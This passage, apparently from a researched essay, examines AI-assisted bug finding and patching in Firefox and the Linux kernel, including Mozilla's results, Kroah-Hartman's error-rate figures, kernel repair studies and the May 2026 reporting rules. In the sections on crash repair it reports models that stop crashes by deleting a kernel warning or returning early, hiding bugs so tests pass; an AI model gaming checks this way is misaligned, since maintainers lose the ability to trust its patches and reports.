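Firefox was a stricter test because Mozilla's engineers judged the results. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked Opus 4.6 to find old vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. It found a high proportion of them, but it might have seen their descriptions in training. They then had it search the current version for bugs that nobody had reported.

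After twenty minutes Claude reported a use-after-free bug in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine, two more confirmed it again, and the team sent Mozilla a description with a patch written by Claude. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. The search lasted two weeks, covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla classified 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, and the remaining 90 as other bugs.

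About a fifth of the reports therefore described vulnerabilities, a little above the 15 to 16 per cent that Stenberg gave for curl. Even a well-equipped team working with the maintainers found mostly ordinary bugs.

Mozilla then built its own harness, which ran many searches in parallel, each on its own temporary virtual machine and aimed at one file. Mozilla connected these searches to its process for removing duplicates, triaging bugs and shipping fixes. It began with Opus 4.6 and later switched to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

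Mozilla also partly answered the objection about missing details by making 12 of the bug reports public much earlier than it normally would, so that outsiders could examine them.

There is less evidence about the kernel. Ben Asher and colleagues mention that Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities there too, but don't say how many. Their co-author Nicholas Carlini had hundreds of kernel crashes from his searches and had confirmed five as real bugs, according to mtlynch, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. The commenter points out that these counts don't give a success rate, because Carlini had not had time to go through the rest.

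### "Fuzzy pattern matching"

Kroah-Hartman accepts that these tools find real bugs, but he doesn't think they understand the code. When asked in hanno's discussion thread whether older tools would have found the same bugs, he guessed not, since none had. He called what the models do "just 'fuzzy pattern matching'" and said they are good at it. In his slides from the summer, he wrote that they are only pattern matchers, under the heading "The bots are dumb".

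He saw Anthropic's 500 flaws the same way. He told OpenSSF that the company had basically taken old CVEs and looked for places where the same mistake was still unfixed. He had run similar scripts on the kernel, and they caught some things and showed that the kernel developers had stopped running a few of their own tests.

His own patches support him. *[PATCH] HID* (2026) repairs a function that prepares numbers for devices such as keyboards and mice. The function works with 32-bit numbers, but a faulty device could give a field size of up to 256 bits. A similar function had the same flaw until an earlier fix capped the size at 32. He supposed that nobody had made the same change here because the automatic fuzzer syzbot "hadn't figured out how to fuzz a device the same way". The patch copies that cap in three lines. Noticing that one of two similar functions lacks a check is a plain case of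 pattern matching, and it found a bug that a fuzzer had missed.

Some people who rate the models more highly give a similar explanation. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thinks finding vulnerabilities may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem. He reasons that the work depends on patterns, a huge number of examples are public, and a test shows whether a guess was right.

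Anthropic's description only partly matches Kroah-Hartman's. It includes looking through past fixes for similar bugs that nobody had addressed, and spotting patterns that tend to cause problems. But it also includes understanding a piece of code's logic well enough to know which input would break it.

The Firefox bugs are harder to fit into his view. One was 15 years old and required carefully combining unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. Another depended on trust between parts of Firefox. A part that an attacker might already control could send an image to a more privileged part, which would then decode it. Mozilla describes the reasoning about trust in that case as difficult to automate, and it is close to what Boccassi had found lacking in the reports to systemd. In a passage quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla also reports finding no category of vulnerability that people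 can discover and Mythos Preview cannot.

Kroah-Hartman and Mozilla were judging different tools. He was assessing short patches made with a desktop computer and reports from the public, while Mozilla had one of the strongest models available and a harness built for its own code. "Pattern matching" is also broad enough to describe much of what a human expert does. The term seems fair for the clanker patches he has explained in detail, but too narrow for the more intricate Firefox bugs.

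The disagreement affects how long developers can expect the reports to keep coming in large numbers. If models could find only repeats of known mistakes, developers could expect fewer reports once they had fixed those. But many more bugs arise from combinations of distant parts of the code, so the reports could continue for longer if models can find those too.

### Why the reports got better

Kroah-Hartman guessed, in comments to The Register, that either the tools had improved or more people had started looking. Mozilla attributes what it saw to more capable models and much better techniques for using them. Bug reporters may also be checking their reports more carefully before sending them.

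The release dates are some evidence that better models improved the reports. Opus 4.6 appeared on 5 February, about three weeks before the change that Kroah-Hartman noticed. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was available in late 2025, when Boccassi saw reports to systemd improve. Models were also scoring higher on security tests. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), Ben Asher and colleagues write that Claude's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, doubled in the six months to September 2025. Its rate on CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, doubled in the four months to early February 2026. These are Anthropic's results for its own models, and the tests don't measure how many false reports a model produces.

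Mozilla's experience is closer to a direct comparison, because its engineers could change the model and keep the rest of the system. They found that a newer model found more potential bugs, wrote better tests to demonstrate them and explained them more clearly. In Mozilla's April figures, Mythos Preview accounted for the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and about 37 fixed in other releases, while other models in the same system accounted for about 37 more. Mozilla doesn't report how much work it gave each model, so ability may not account for the whole gap. Mythos Preview can't explain the better kernel reports that Kroah-Hartman described in March, because Anthropic didn't announce it until April.

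Better software around the models would explain why some people got good results earlier than others. Tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI were producing real fixes for curl well before the public's reports improved. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* makes a similar point about Anthropic's February announcement, and its author had discussed the same conclusion with the researcher Joshua Rogers the previous October. On this view, people who knew how to use the models could already get good results in 2025, and this became common in early 2026.

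The effects of better models and better tooling are hard to separate, even for the 500 flaws Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. The company stresses that the model needed no tooling made for the task. But it did have debuggers and fuzzers, which help only if a model is capable enough to use them. An older model in a modern harness might discard its false positives and still find few real bugs. Outsiders also cannot sort the kernel's bug reports by model or method, because the reports are confidential.

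There is good evidence that more people and more money were involved. Shostack + Associates' *Vulnerability Finding* cites an announcement by OpenAI, an account of successful research by AISLE, and Anthropic's 500 flaws as signs of an inflection point. Duplicate reports on the kernel's security list also suggest that several people were searching the same code. Searching had also become cheap. Kroah-Hartman's slides cite a case study by an unnamed person who spent $10,000 over three days on 200 targets and got 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 each. A participant in the thread with Böck thought the models were heavily subsidised and wondered whether people would still do this if they had to pay the real cost of running them.

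More searching explains the increase in reports better than it explains their improved accuracy. If the same sort of people had sent more of the same sort of reports, the kernel would have received more slop. New participants could raise the average quality only if they were more skilled than the earlier ones or had better tools. Some were clearly more skilled, such as the security companies whose early reports Böck described. But both he and Kroah-Hartman saw good reports coming from many sources, which suggests the tools had become good enough for less expert users.

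Careful checking made Anthropic's Firefox bug reports easier to handle. Mozilla highlighted the short test cases, which let its engineers confirm each bug quickly, and it began landing fixes within hours. It is less clear whether reporters in general became more careful. The evidence comes mostly from professional teams, and a harness now does much of the checking that a conscientious person would once have done by hand. Even at Anthropic, human checking soon became the slow part of the process. After the researchers had validated several bugs themselves, Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk, including crashes they weren't sure were related to security.

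## What "two-thirds correct" measures

Kroah-Hartman's other statement in March was about patches. Its two-thirds figure describes one small, informal trial, although having a number makes the statement look firmer than his remarks about reports.

### One prompt, 60 patches

Kroah-Hartman said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that he gave a model "a really stupid prompt" and got back 60 problems with a fix for each. About two-thirds of the patches were correct, and even the roughly one-third that were wrong pointed to "a relatively real problem".

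The correct patches still needed cleanup, better descriptions and some work to fit them into the kernel before they could be merged. The descriptions may have been poor because the models "throw changelog text at you," as Kroah-Hartman complains in his slides from the summer. He also says they want to add too many comments to the code.

The two-thirds figure comes from Kroah-Hartman's own experiment, not from patches other people sent in, so it doesn't measure what share of AI-written submissions are correct or what share the maintainers accept. Those shares also depend on who submits the patches. A submitter may have tested the patch and discarded nine others, or may not be able to read C.

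He also seems to have had easy repairs in mind. He said AI could already produce dozens of usable patches for "simple little error conditions". Kernel code constantly requests resources, such as memory, that may not be available, and it has to check each time whether the request failed. When a check is missing, the patch is often two or three lines long and looks like thousands of others. He told OpenSSF much the same about outside input, which developers sometimes forget to check, and said the models catch these omissions well. Fixing a deadlock, in which two parts of the kernel wait for each other forever, is a different kind of work, and nothing in his description suggests that the 60 included many such fixes.

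Much else about the trial is unknown:

- **The model.** It could have been a small one on his own computer or the strongest one on sale.
- **The code.** A model will find more easy mistakes in a neglected driver than in code that hundreds of developers have already read.
- **The judge.** Presumably Kroah-Hartman assessed the patches himself. He is well qualified, but a specialist in the affected code might have disagreed with him.
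- **The test.** A patch might count as right because it reads well, because it compiles, because the bug no longer occurs, or because a maintainer merged it.

The missing test matters most. Researchers who applied two tests to the same AI-written patches got very different success rates.

### The margin of error

Suppose that exactly 40 of the 60 patches were right. Another 60 from the same model, prompt and code might have included 35 good ones, or 45, just by chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which underlying success rates are compatible with such a result. For a share *p* of *n* cases, its limits at the 95 per cent level are

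$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With *p* at two-thirds and *n* at 60, this comes to 0.657 plus or minus 0.116, so the model's real success rate could have been anywhere from about 54 to 77 per cent.

Even that range is too narrow, because Kroah-Hartman said "about" two-thirds, which could mean 38 patches or 42. The interval for 38 starts at 51 per cent, and the one for 42 ends at 80 per cent.

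The formula also assumes that the patches are independent, and patches from a single prompt probably aren't. If a model finds the same missing check in five similar drivers and writes the same repair five times, the repairs are likely to be all right or all wrong, so they provide little more evidence than one result. In an extreme, hypothetical case where all 60 patches came in groups of five like that, there would be only 12 independent results, and eight right out of 12 gives an interval of 39 to 86 per cent.

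The interval accounts only for chance variation within one set-up. No formula can correct it for mistakes in judging the patches, or extend it to another model, a better prompt or a different part of the kernel.

### Real problems, right patches and missed bugs

Two-thirds is the share of patches that were correct, and a higher share of the reported problems were real. Taken literally, Kroah-Hartman's words mean that all 60 problems were at least "relatively" real, including the 20 or so that came with a bad patch. On that reading, the model had almost no false positives. But "relatively" is vague and could cover untidy code that can never fail, which a stricter judge would call a false positive.

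A maintainer can discard a report of an imaginary problem. If the problem is real but the patch is wrong, the maintainer should discard only the patch and keep the bug report.

Neither share measures how many bugs the model overlooked. A Slashdot commenter, gweihir, raised this objection to the March interview, arguing that whether people still have to review all the code themselves depends on the missed bugs. As an invented example, if the code contained 80 bugs and a model found 60, it would have missed a quarter of them. If the code contained 600 and the model found the same 60, it would have missed nine-tenths, and two-thirds of its patches could still be right.

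Nobody can directly measure the miss rate in ordinary kernel code, because there is no complete list of its bugs. A test on known bugs, like Anthropic's with old versions of Firefox, is only a rough substitute.

### What checking costs

The share of patches that are correct largely determines whether the output is worth reading. Suppose a maintainer needs 30 minutes to check each patch, so 60 patches take 30 hours. If 40 are correct, the maintainer spends 45 minutes for each correct patch. If only 5 per cent are correct, that leaves three, at 10 hours each.

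The time spent per good fix is the time it takes to check a patch divided by the share of patches that are correct, so it rises steeply as that share gets small. A developer who would need two hours to find and fix such a bug unaided saves time by checking the patches if two-thirds of them are correct. If only 5 per cent were correct, it would be quicker to ignore them and read the code.

The 30-minute figure is invented but not outlandish. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that just compiling and testing a single kernel patch can take at least that long, though the maintainer can do something else while the computer runs.

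The example leaves out the cleanup that Kroah-Hartman mentioned. If each of the 40 good patches needs 20 minutes of cleanup, the time per good patch rises from 45 minutes to 65. The example also counts the time spent on the 20 bad patches as wasted, but that time isn't all wasted if each of them shows where a real bug is. And it assumes that checking catches every bad patch, when one that slips through can take up far more than half an hour.

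Who checks the patches also matters. In March the person who wrote the prompt presumably checked them too. If Kroah-Hartman had sent the 60 patches unread to another maintainer, he would have spent a few minutes and the other maintainer 30 hours. One reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down over this sort of burden. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much".

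Maintainers already have little time to spare. At the start of September 2026, Kroah-Hartman posted that his to-do mailbox held 1,732 USB-related messages from the previous few weeks. He didn't say how many involved AI, and many were probably replies rather than patches.

### Kroah-Hartman's later figures

Kroah-Hartman has given several more figures since the interview. He was not measuring the same thing each time, although the later figures sound like updates of the first.

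| Occasion | The model's task | His figure |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, March 2026 | Find problems and fix them | About two-thirds of 60 patches right |
| Podcast, probably recorded in spring 2026 | Fix security bugs that people had reported | Works about two-thirds of the time |
| Slides, summer 2026 | Not stated | "Best" models wrong a quarter of the time |
| Staging announcement, August 2026 | Find suspected security issues | At least a third of results wrong or harmful |

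The podcast figure is for security bugs that had already been reported, so the model didn't have to find them. Kroah-Hartman gave the bugs to a local model, which wrote what he called a dumb, stupid patch. He said the patch "kind of works" about two-thirds of the time and gives the developers something to start from. "Kind of works" is a lower standard than "right", and maintainers had merged only a few of the patches. He made the two remarks within weeks of each other, so the matching fractions may reflect one general impression rather than two separate counts.

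The one-quarter figure comes from the slide headed "The bots lie". Kroah-Hartman put "best" in quotation marks there and linked to a message he had sent in mid-July, but he did not define "wrong", which could mean false reports, bad patches or both. Bad patches are slightly more likely, because the slide comes soon after one on using a model to fix code.

The August figure comes from Kroah-Hartman's announcement that he would refuse AI-written patches to the staging drivers, except security fixes that the sender had tested on the actual hardware (gregkh, 2026). He said that models were good at finding suspected security issues, but at least a third of their results were "flat out wrong or harmful" (quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*). A reply in the thread shows that he meant even the best current tools and the next generation.

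"Results" probably covers reports and patches, since a patch can do harm in a way that a report cannot. If he meant that a third of the reported problems were false, this is a harsher verdict than the one in March, when even the bad patches had pointed to real problems.

Kroah-Hartman used "at least a third" and "a quarter" at nearly the same time, since he published the August announcement about a week before the talk for which he made the slides. Samuel's notes on the talk give both, as a range. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as a trend in which the models improved until July and then got worse. A trial the size of the one in March also couldn't distinguish between the two rates, because a quarter wrong would mean 45 good patches out of 60 instead of 40, a difference well inside the margin of error.

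Kroah-Hartman is more optimistic in his slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, where he wrote that open models run locally are all "good enough" and will find and fix almost all issues. He was urging companies to use the models they had instead of waiting for better ones. The claim doesn't contradict his error rates, because a model could find nearly every bug in a program and still report many that don't exist. But the claim depends on how many bugs the models miss, and he gives no figures for that.

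### When the crash stops but the bug remains

Researchers have tested AI repair of kernel bugs more systematically, mostly on crashes found by the fuzzer syzbot. These crashes often come with a reproducer, so a computer can check whether a patch stops the crash.

*kAgent* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates how a developer works. It gives a language model the crash report, the source code and a shortened record of the functions that ran before the crash. The model proposes several explanations and ranks them, then writes patches for the most promising one. The system discards patches that don't compile, builds a kernel with the patch that best fits the explanation and runs the reproducer. If the kernel still crashes, the model uses that result in its next attempt.

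They tried this on 279 old crashes. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system stopped about 65 per cent of them when it was told which files the developers had changed, and 54.5 per cent when it had to work that out from the crash report.

The method made a large difference. On the 117 bugs with the least code to read, an earlier approach, simply asking for ten patches, stopped 10 crashes. The full procedure stopped about 58 with an older Gemini model and 77 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kroah-Hartman's crude prompt did well by comparison, which is one more reason to suspect that he had easier bugs, a better model or both.

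The researchers then compared 79 of the crash-stopping patches by hand with the developers' fixes and judged 26 to be equivalent. Another 12 dealt with the right cause and would have helped a developer, but added or left out something. The other 41, just over half, were incorrect because they stopped the crash by changing or removing something the kernel was supposed to do. In one case, the reproducer triggered a warning that the kernel prints when it reaches a state it should never be in. The model deleted the warning, whereas the developers had added code to handle the situation.

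In 2026 Huang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, repeated the exercise with newer models and 534 newer bugs, which syzbot had reported between April 2024 and December 2025. They let each model spend up to $5.60 per bug. They ran the reproducer 25 times on every patched kernel because many kernel crashes happen only some of the time.

| Model | Crash stopped | Crash stopped and patch equivalent to the developers' |
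|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 8% |

The true share of valid patches lies between the two columns. The first column overstates it, as the deleted warning shows, and the second understates it by requiring the same structure and logic as the developers' patch, even though a bug can have more than one good fix. For a crash in the driver for Wacom drawing tablets, kAgent put a check for a zero packet length in a different function from the one the developers chose and returned a different error code. Mathai and colleagues still counted that as a proper repair.

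Another language model classified which patches were equivalent, using the majority result of nine votes. The researchers tested it on the 79 patches that people had already assessed, and its results matched theirs about 90 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to trust the approximate size of the gap, but not the exact figure.

An experiment in which Huang and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro test its patches against the reproducer as it worked helps explain the gap. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 58 to 75 per cent, but the share of equivalent patches stayed at about 15 per cent. At least some of the extra successes came from hiding the crash, for example by returning early from a function so that the faulty code never ran.

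Testing works much better for finding bugs than for checking fixes. A harness can remove so many false reports because a crash proves that something is wrong. But when a patch stops the crash, that proves only that this reproducer no longer causes one. A model that keeps adjusting its patch until the crash stops may have fixed the bug or only hidden it, and the test can't show which.

Kroah-Hartman's two-thirds falls between the strict and the generous figures, so the research neither confirms nor contradicts it. The researchers also used crashes, many of them intricate, while he spoke of simple error checks. Both studies used models from 2025, and stronger ones have since come out.

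His podcast figure is a closer match, because there too the model started from a known bug and had to write a patch. If "kind of works" meant that the bug no longer occurred, two-thirds is roughly in line with the crash-stopping rates of 70 and 74 per cent. In that case, perhaps half of those patches, or fewer, were repairs a developer would have wanted to keep. This is a guess about what he meant, but it would fit his remark that only a few were merged.

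The studies may overstate the models' ability because some of the test bugs had public fixes that a model could have seen in training. Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' patch for 16.7 per cent of the bugs fixed by January 2025, its published knowledge cutoff, and 13.6 per cent of those fixed later.

The 534 bugs included only those that the researchers could reproduce. Bugs that depend on timing, such as those caused by two processors changing the same data at once, are often hard to reproduce. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) found that 45 per cent of such bugs in the syzbot records they examined had no reproducer, compared with 22 per cent of the rest.

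### Why people's patches need revising too

People rarely write perfect kernel patches, so getting a third wrong is not as bad as it sounds. Kroah-Hartman told OpenSSF that when he sent in his first driver, other developers immediately replied with a list of mistakes. He hadn't known that the kernel might be running on two processors at once.

*Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. Bai and Zhang collected 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed, and recovered the mailing-list discussions for about 5,000. In 1,099 cases the fix went through more than one version, sometimes for several reasons at once. The most common reason was the written description, which was a factor in 27 per cent of those cases. Incorrect code was a factor in 25 per cent, the design of the interface between pieces of code in 22 per cent, and timing errors and incomplete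 fixes in about 17 per cent each.

Kroah-Hartman also had to improve the descriptions in the AI's good patches. Other maintainers rely on these descriptions to decide whether a change is needed and whether to copy it into older kernels.

The same figures can be roughly compared with the incorrect third of Kroah-Hartman's 60 patches. Between about 6 and 13 per cent of the 5,000 fixes had an earlier version that contained incorrect code or a timing error, or was incomplete, depending on how much those categories overlap. That is well below a third, but the developers chose which patches to send, so the figures leave out the drafts they discarded, whereas the 60 patches in the trial were the model's unfiltered output.

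Even a merged patch can be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that at least 4.1 per cent of the fixes in these records repaired an earlier fix, and that at least 2.1 per cent later needed repair. One networking fix made the kernel hold on to a certain object while it closed a connection. Some connections never have that object, so the fix introduced a bug, and a second patch had to make the step conditional on the object being there. Neither the experienced people who reviewed the first patch nor any automatic test caught the mistake, because much of what makes kernel code correct exists only as unwritten rules about which code owns a piece of memory and which code may lock it.

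So whatever test Kroah-Hartman used in March, some of his 40 good patches might later have turned out to be bad. Maintainers do accept many AI-written fixes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, Torvalds credited them with most of the progress in what was then the latest kernel. Maintainers had already accepted those fixes, so their number doesn't show how many others the developers had to read and reject.

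## Duplicate reports and the May 2026 rules for AI-found bugs

A correct bug report can still waste a maintainer's time if other people have already reported the same bug. By May 2026, the kernel's security list was receiving so many duplicates that the developers changed their rules on secrecy.

### How correct reports overload a private list

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part of the kernel contains 50 bugs that current tools can find, and that everyone who runs such a tool finds ten of them at random. Each person then misses any given bug with probability 0.8, so *n* people together can expect to find

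$$50\left(1-0.8^{n}\right)$$

different bugs. Two people send 20 reports about 18 bugs, and five people send 50 reports about 34 bugs. Twenty people send 200 reports about 49 bugs, which makes roughly 150 of the reports duplicates, although every one is correct. Real tools probably overlap more than this, because an easy bug will turn up in nearly everyone's results.

On a private list, somebody has to answer all 200 reports. Reporters can't see one another's messages, so the second person to find a bug can't tell that someone has already reported it. Whoever does the triage has to notice that two reports with different titles describe the same bug, check whether a fix exists, and reply to both people.

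Many reports also arrive at the wrong address. In April, after a difficult week on the list, Tarreau sent Kroah-Hartman some changes to the reporting guide (*Documentation*, 2026). In one, he explained how to find the right maintainers, hoping the team would no longer have to do this itself for 90 per cent of reports. In others, he asked reporters for a working email address and one bug per report.

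Duplicates first became a daily event in March. On 6 May Tarreau wrote that their number had exploded over the last few weeks, with up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Two days later Tarreau said the list had received about one duplicate a day over the previous week, and compared reading it to taking a shower under Niagara Falls. Some reports were so long that the team just asked the senders to shorten and resend them.

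One duplicate a day is fewer than these descriptions suggest. In March, Tarreau put the rate at five to ten reports a day, so one duplicate would be 10 to 20 per cent of the daily total, or less if the total had grown since. Most reports must still have described a bug that nobody else had reported to the list. A handful of people had to deal with the duplicates as well as misdirected reports, overlong reports and reports of bugs that already had a fix.

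### Torvalds's statement of 17 May

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes from Torvalds's 17 May announcement of the fourth test version of Linux 7.1, in which he wrote that a continued flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with enormous duplication because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He said people on the list were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier, which he called "entirely pointless churn". He also said that AI tools were great if they helped, and asked people who wanted to add value to read the documentation and write a patch.

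Seven weeks earlier, Kroah-Hartman had sounded much calmer. "For the kernel, we can handle it," he told The Register in a part of the March interview that skybrian reprinted. He also said that the increase was real and not slowing down.

The two men were talking about different groups of people. For the kernel's thousands of developers as a whole, ten more correct reports a day is a small addition to their work. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports that Kroah-Hartman said in May he could see no real increase in bug fixes, which is plausible for a project whose stable trees were already taking 50 changes a day. But the security list is a single mailbox that a few people read, and it had become a bottleneck even though the wider project could handle the reports. Consistent with this, Kroah-Hartman wanted in May to send more reports to the public lists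 because the normal way of handling bugs "works very well", especially when a report includes a fix.

A Slashdot commenter objected that a project with this problem needs a bug-reporting system that handles duplicates efficiently. The kernel's developers take security reports only by email, and a tracking system could at least group similar reports. But if the entries stayed private, reporters still couldn't check whether someone else had already reported the same bug.

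### What a reporter now has to do

Tarreau posted a draft of new rules on 3 May and a revised version on 9 May. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, passed them on to Torvalds, who merged them on 15 May. Corbet explained the hurry in a note, preserved in the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, saying he hoped that some of the people reporting bugs might read the rules.

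The requirements for AI-assisted reports barely changed between Tarreau's draft and the text now in the Linux kernel documentation. A report has to be short and begin with a clear summary and the critical details, such as the affected files and versions. AI tools tend to produce several sections of detail, so whoever triages the report has to search for these facts.

The report also has to be in plain text. AI tools often add Markdown symbols for headings and bold type, which get in the way when developers quote or forward an email.

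Reporters must describe only the impact they can verify, such as that a bug lets any user take control of the network settings. They should leave out theoretical consequences. AI tools generate elaborate ones because they often fail to account for the kernel's threat model.

The reporter must have the tool write a reproducer and then test it thoroughly. If the tool can't write one, or it doesn't work, the bug may well not exist. Good harnesses already run this check automatically.

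Finally, the reporter should have the tool write a fix, test it, and add a "Fixes" tag. Tarreau reasons that many AI tools write code better than they evaluate it. If nobody can test the fix because the hardware is too rare, the bug is probably not a security bug.

Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements. Reporters should also consider whether anyone uses the code. A file with a single maintainer and no changes for more than a year probably has almost no users left, and an unimportant bug in it isn't worth the maintainer's time.

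The rules on whom to write to changed more. Before May, the Linux kernel documentation required anyone sending a private report to copy in the security team. Tarreau argued that this was unnecessary because most groups of maintainers handled reports well by themselves. Reporters must now copy in the security list if they are writing to only one or two people, so that small teams can get help. When writing to a larger team, they should copy in the list for their first few reports, or if nobody has answered within a week.

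Tarreau's draft had no separate secrecy rule for bugs found with AI. After an exchange with Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, he added one under which anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". The reporter may mention that a reproducer exists but may not post it, and maintainers can ask for it privately. Kroah-Hartman replied that the new wording looked good to him.

The merged text doesn't ban sending AI reports to the security list. On 8 May Tarreau had wanted them to go only to the maintainers and public lists, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes the final rule in much the same way. Someone who uses AI to find a bug in a driver with one maintainer could conclude that the report should be public and also go to the security list. Under the merged text, reporters who aren't sure whether a bug counts as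 a security bug should still write privately, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on AI. Tarreau told Corbet that he disliked having the decision about where to report spread over several sections and planned to rewrite it.

Later additions include instructions for AI tools. Users should have their assistant read the reporting guide and the threat model first. The assistant should then work on up-to-date source code, verify the bug, write a fix that compiles without warnings, and look up the maintainers. It must start the report with a temporary list of who should receive the patch and who should receive the reproducer, and the human sender removes this list. Reporters must also give the exact kernel version, because "latest mainline" will refer to a different version a day later.

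By early May, Tarreau had noticed that AI tools were good at picking up changes to the documentation and mostly followed its instructions, so it made sense to include rules for them in a guide written for people.

### The threat model

Tarreau put the definition of a security bug in a separate document. Kroah-Hartman had asked for a solid threat model, if only so he could stop repeating "Once a driver is bound to the kernel, we trust the hardware". Tarreau replied that for two weeks he had felt Kroah-Hartman needed a keyboard key to post a link to the threat model.

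The document lists problems that developers will treat as regular bugs, including flaws that affect only outdated kernels and attacks that take far more effort than the result is worth, such as building a complete imitation keyboard to recover seven bytes of leftover memory. A bug that helps only an attacker who has already broken through another protection is a weakness rather than a breach.

Before the merge, Corbet corrected the draft, which implied that a single administrator permission, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, controlled who could alter the kernel's configuration or memory. Several other permissions can give similar power.

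The current version of the rules in the Linux kernel documentation is stricter about hardware than the one merged in May. If a device breaks the specification its driver was written for, any resulting fault is a regular bug, unless the developers have documented that driver as hardened against hostile input. The May version also excluded fake USB devices, but only as an example of conditions that don't occur in normal use.

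Kroah-Hartman's touchscreen bug from April would fall under this rule, because it occurs only if the touchscreen reports a higher number of readings than it sent. An AI tool could describe the missing check correctly, write a working fix and still be wrong to call the bug a vulnerability. The driver's code doesn't show that the developers have decided to trust the hardware, so reporters now have to give their tools the threat model.

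The document also has gaps. In June a developer, Askar Safin, pointed out that its promise of a "fair share" of the machine's resources would make an unfair division of processor time a security bug. Greg KH (2026), in *Documentation*, asked Safin to be reasonable, since "this isn't a legal document". He was willing to consider doubtful cases one at a time, and wanted the document mainly to reduce the huge number of reports that were obviously not about security.

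### Should an AI-found bug be public?

In a message on 6 May, which Tarreau quoted in full, Torvalds argued that a private list is useful only while a bug is secret. He said that a bug somebody found with more or less standard AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret, so keeping it off the public lists protects nobody and makes it harder to fix. He admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him.

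Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools to find bugs that others had missed, and knew the result depended on how a person worked with the tool, and even more on luck. A skilled person might guide a model to a bug that nobody else would find soon. He wanted an exception for such cases but couldn't see how to word it, because most reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

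Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, suggested letting people publish a reproducer that only crashes the machine, but keeping a report on the security list if its author had written a complete exploit, a program that uses the bug to attack a system (Zijlstra, 2026, *Documentation*). This would have given reporters a clear rule, but it depends on how much work went into the exploit, and a bug that was hard to exploit may have been easy to find. The merged rules keep both reproducers and exploits off the public lists.

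On 8 May, Kroah-Hartman wrote that after "the past 2 weeks, and the past 2 months" he was going to "violently agree" with Torvalds, because the team had seen so many duplicates.

The main objection came the same day from Joshua Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*. He accepted that in theory anyone could find such a bug, but said that it stays hidden until people look for it, and that announcing it shows a large audience something few people knew about. He mentioned Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that he said became public without a patch, though Tarreau disputed this account. Peisach also thought Torvalds's argument went too far, since a person could have found the same bug without AI, and every bug would therefore count as already known.

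Tarreau answered that he had asked a language model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code, and it had found a recently published bug without any hint from him. Nobody needed to point a model at the right file any more. He argued that if one model had found a bug, someone else would probably find it too, and might already be using it.

His reply is a strong argument against comparing these bugs to a needle in a haystack, at least for the kind of bug he was looking for. It is weaker evidence that any particular bug is already known. By his own count, most reports had no duplicate, so the new rule's claim that such bugs "systematically" surface with several researchers at once overstates what the team had seen. However, the team can't tell from the list how many people, including attackers, find a bug and don't report it.

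Kroah-Hartman's slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* put the "mean time to exploit" at 63 days in 2018 and minus seven days in 2026, which would support Tarreau. The negative figure seems to mean that attacks now begin, on average, a week before a flaw becomes public. Kroah-Hartman gives no source for the figures, and such averages normally leave out flaws that nobody exploits.

As a compromise, Tarreau wanted reporters to stop publishing reproducers, the working attack code for a bug. He thought criminals were probably already exploiting these bugs, but that withholding the code would slow down "script kiddies", people who run others' attack programs but can't write their own. He considered them the most damaging group.

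That protection may not last, because the tools that find bugs can often write reproducers too. An attacker could give a public report to a model and ask it for a reproducer, which is much easier than searching the whole kernel for a bug. Peisach's concern therefore remains even if the reporter follows the rules.

The effect of losing secrecy depends mostly on how quickly the fix arrives. Developers usually posted fixes publicly under the old system too, so reporters now give up secrecy only between the report and the fix. That period is very short if a good patch comes with the report, but a serious bug that takes three weeks to repair leaves users exposed for three weeks. The disclosure rule is therefore defensible largely because reporters are also required to send a tested fix.

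Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since the kernel has a finite number of bugs. Tarreau replied that the team regularly updates the documentation as circumstances change.

### Do hosted models pass bugs on?

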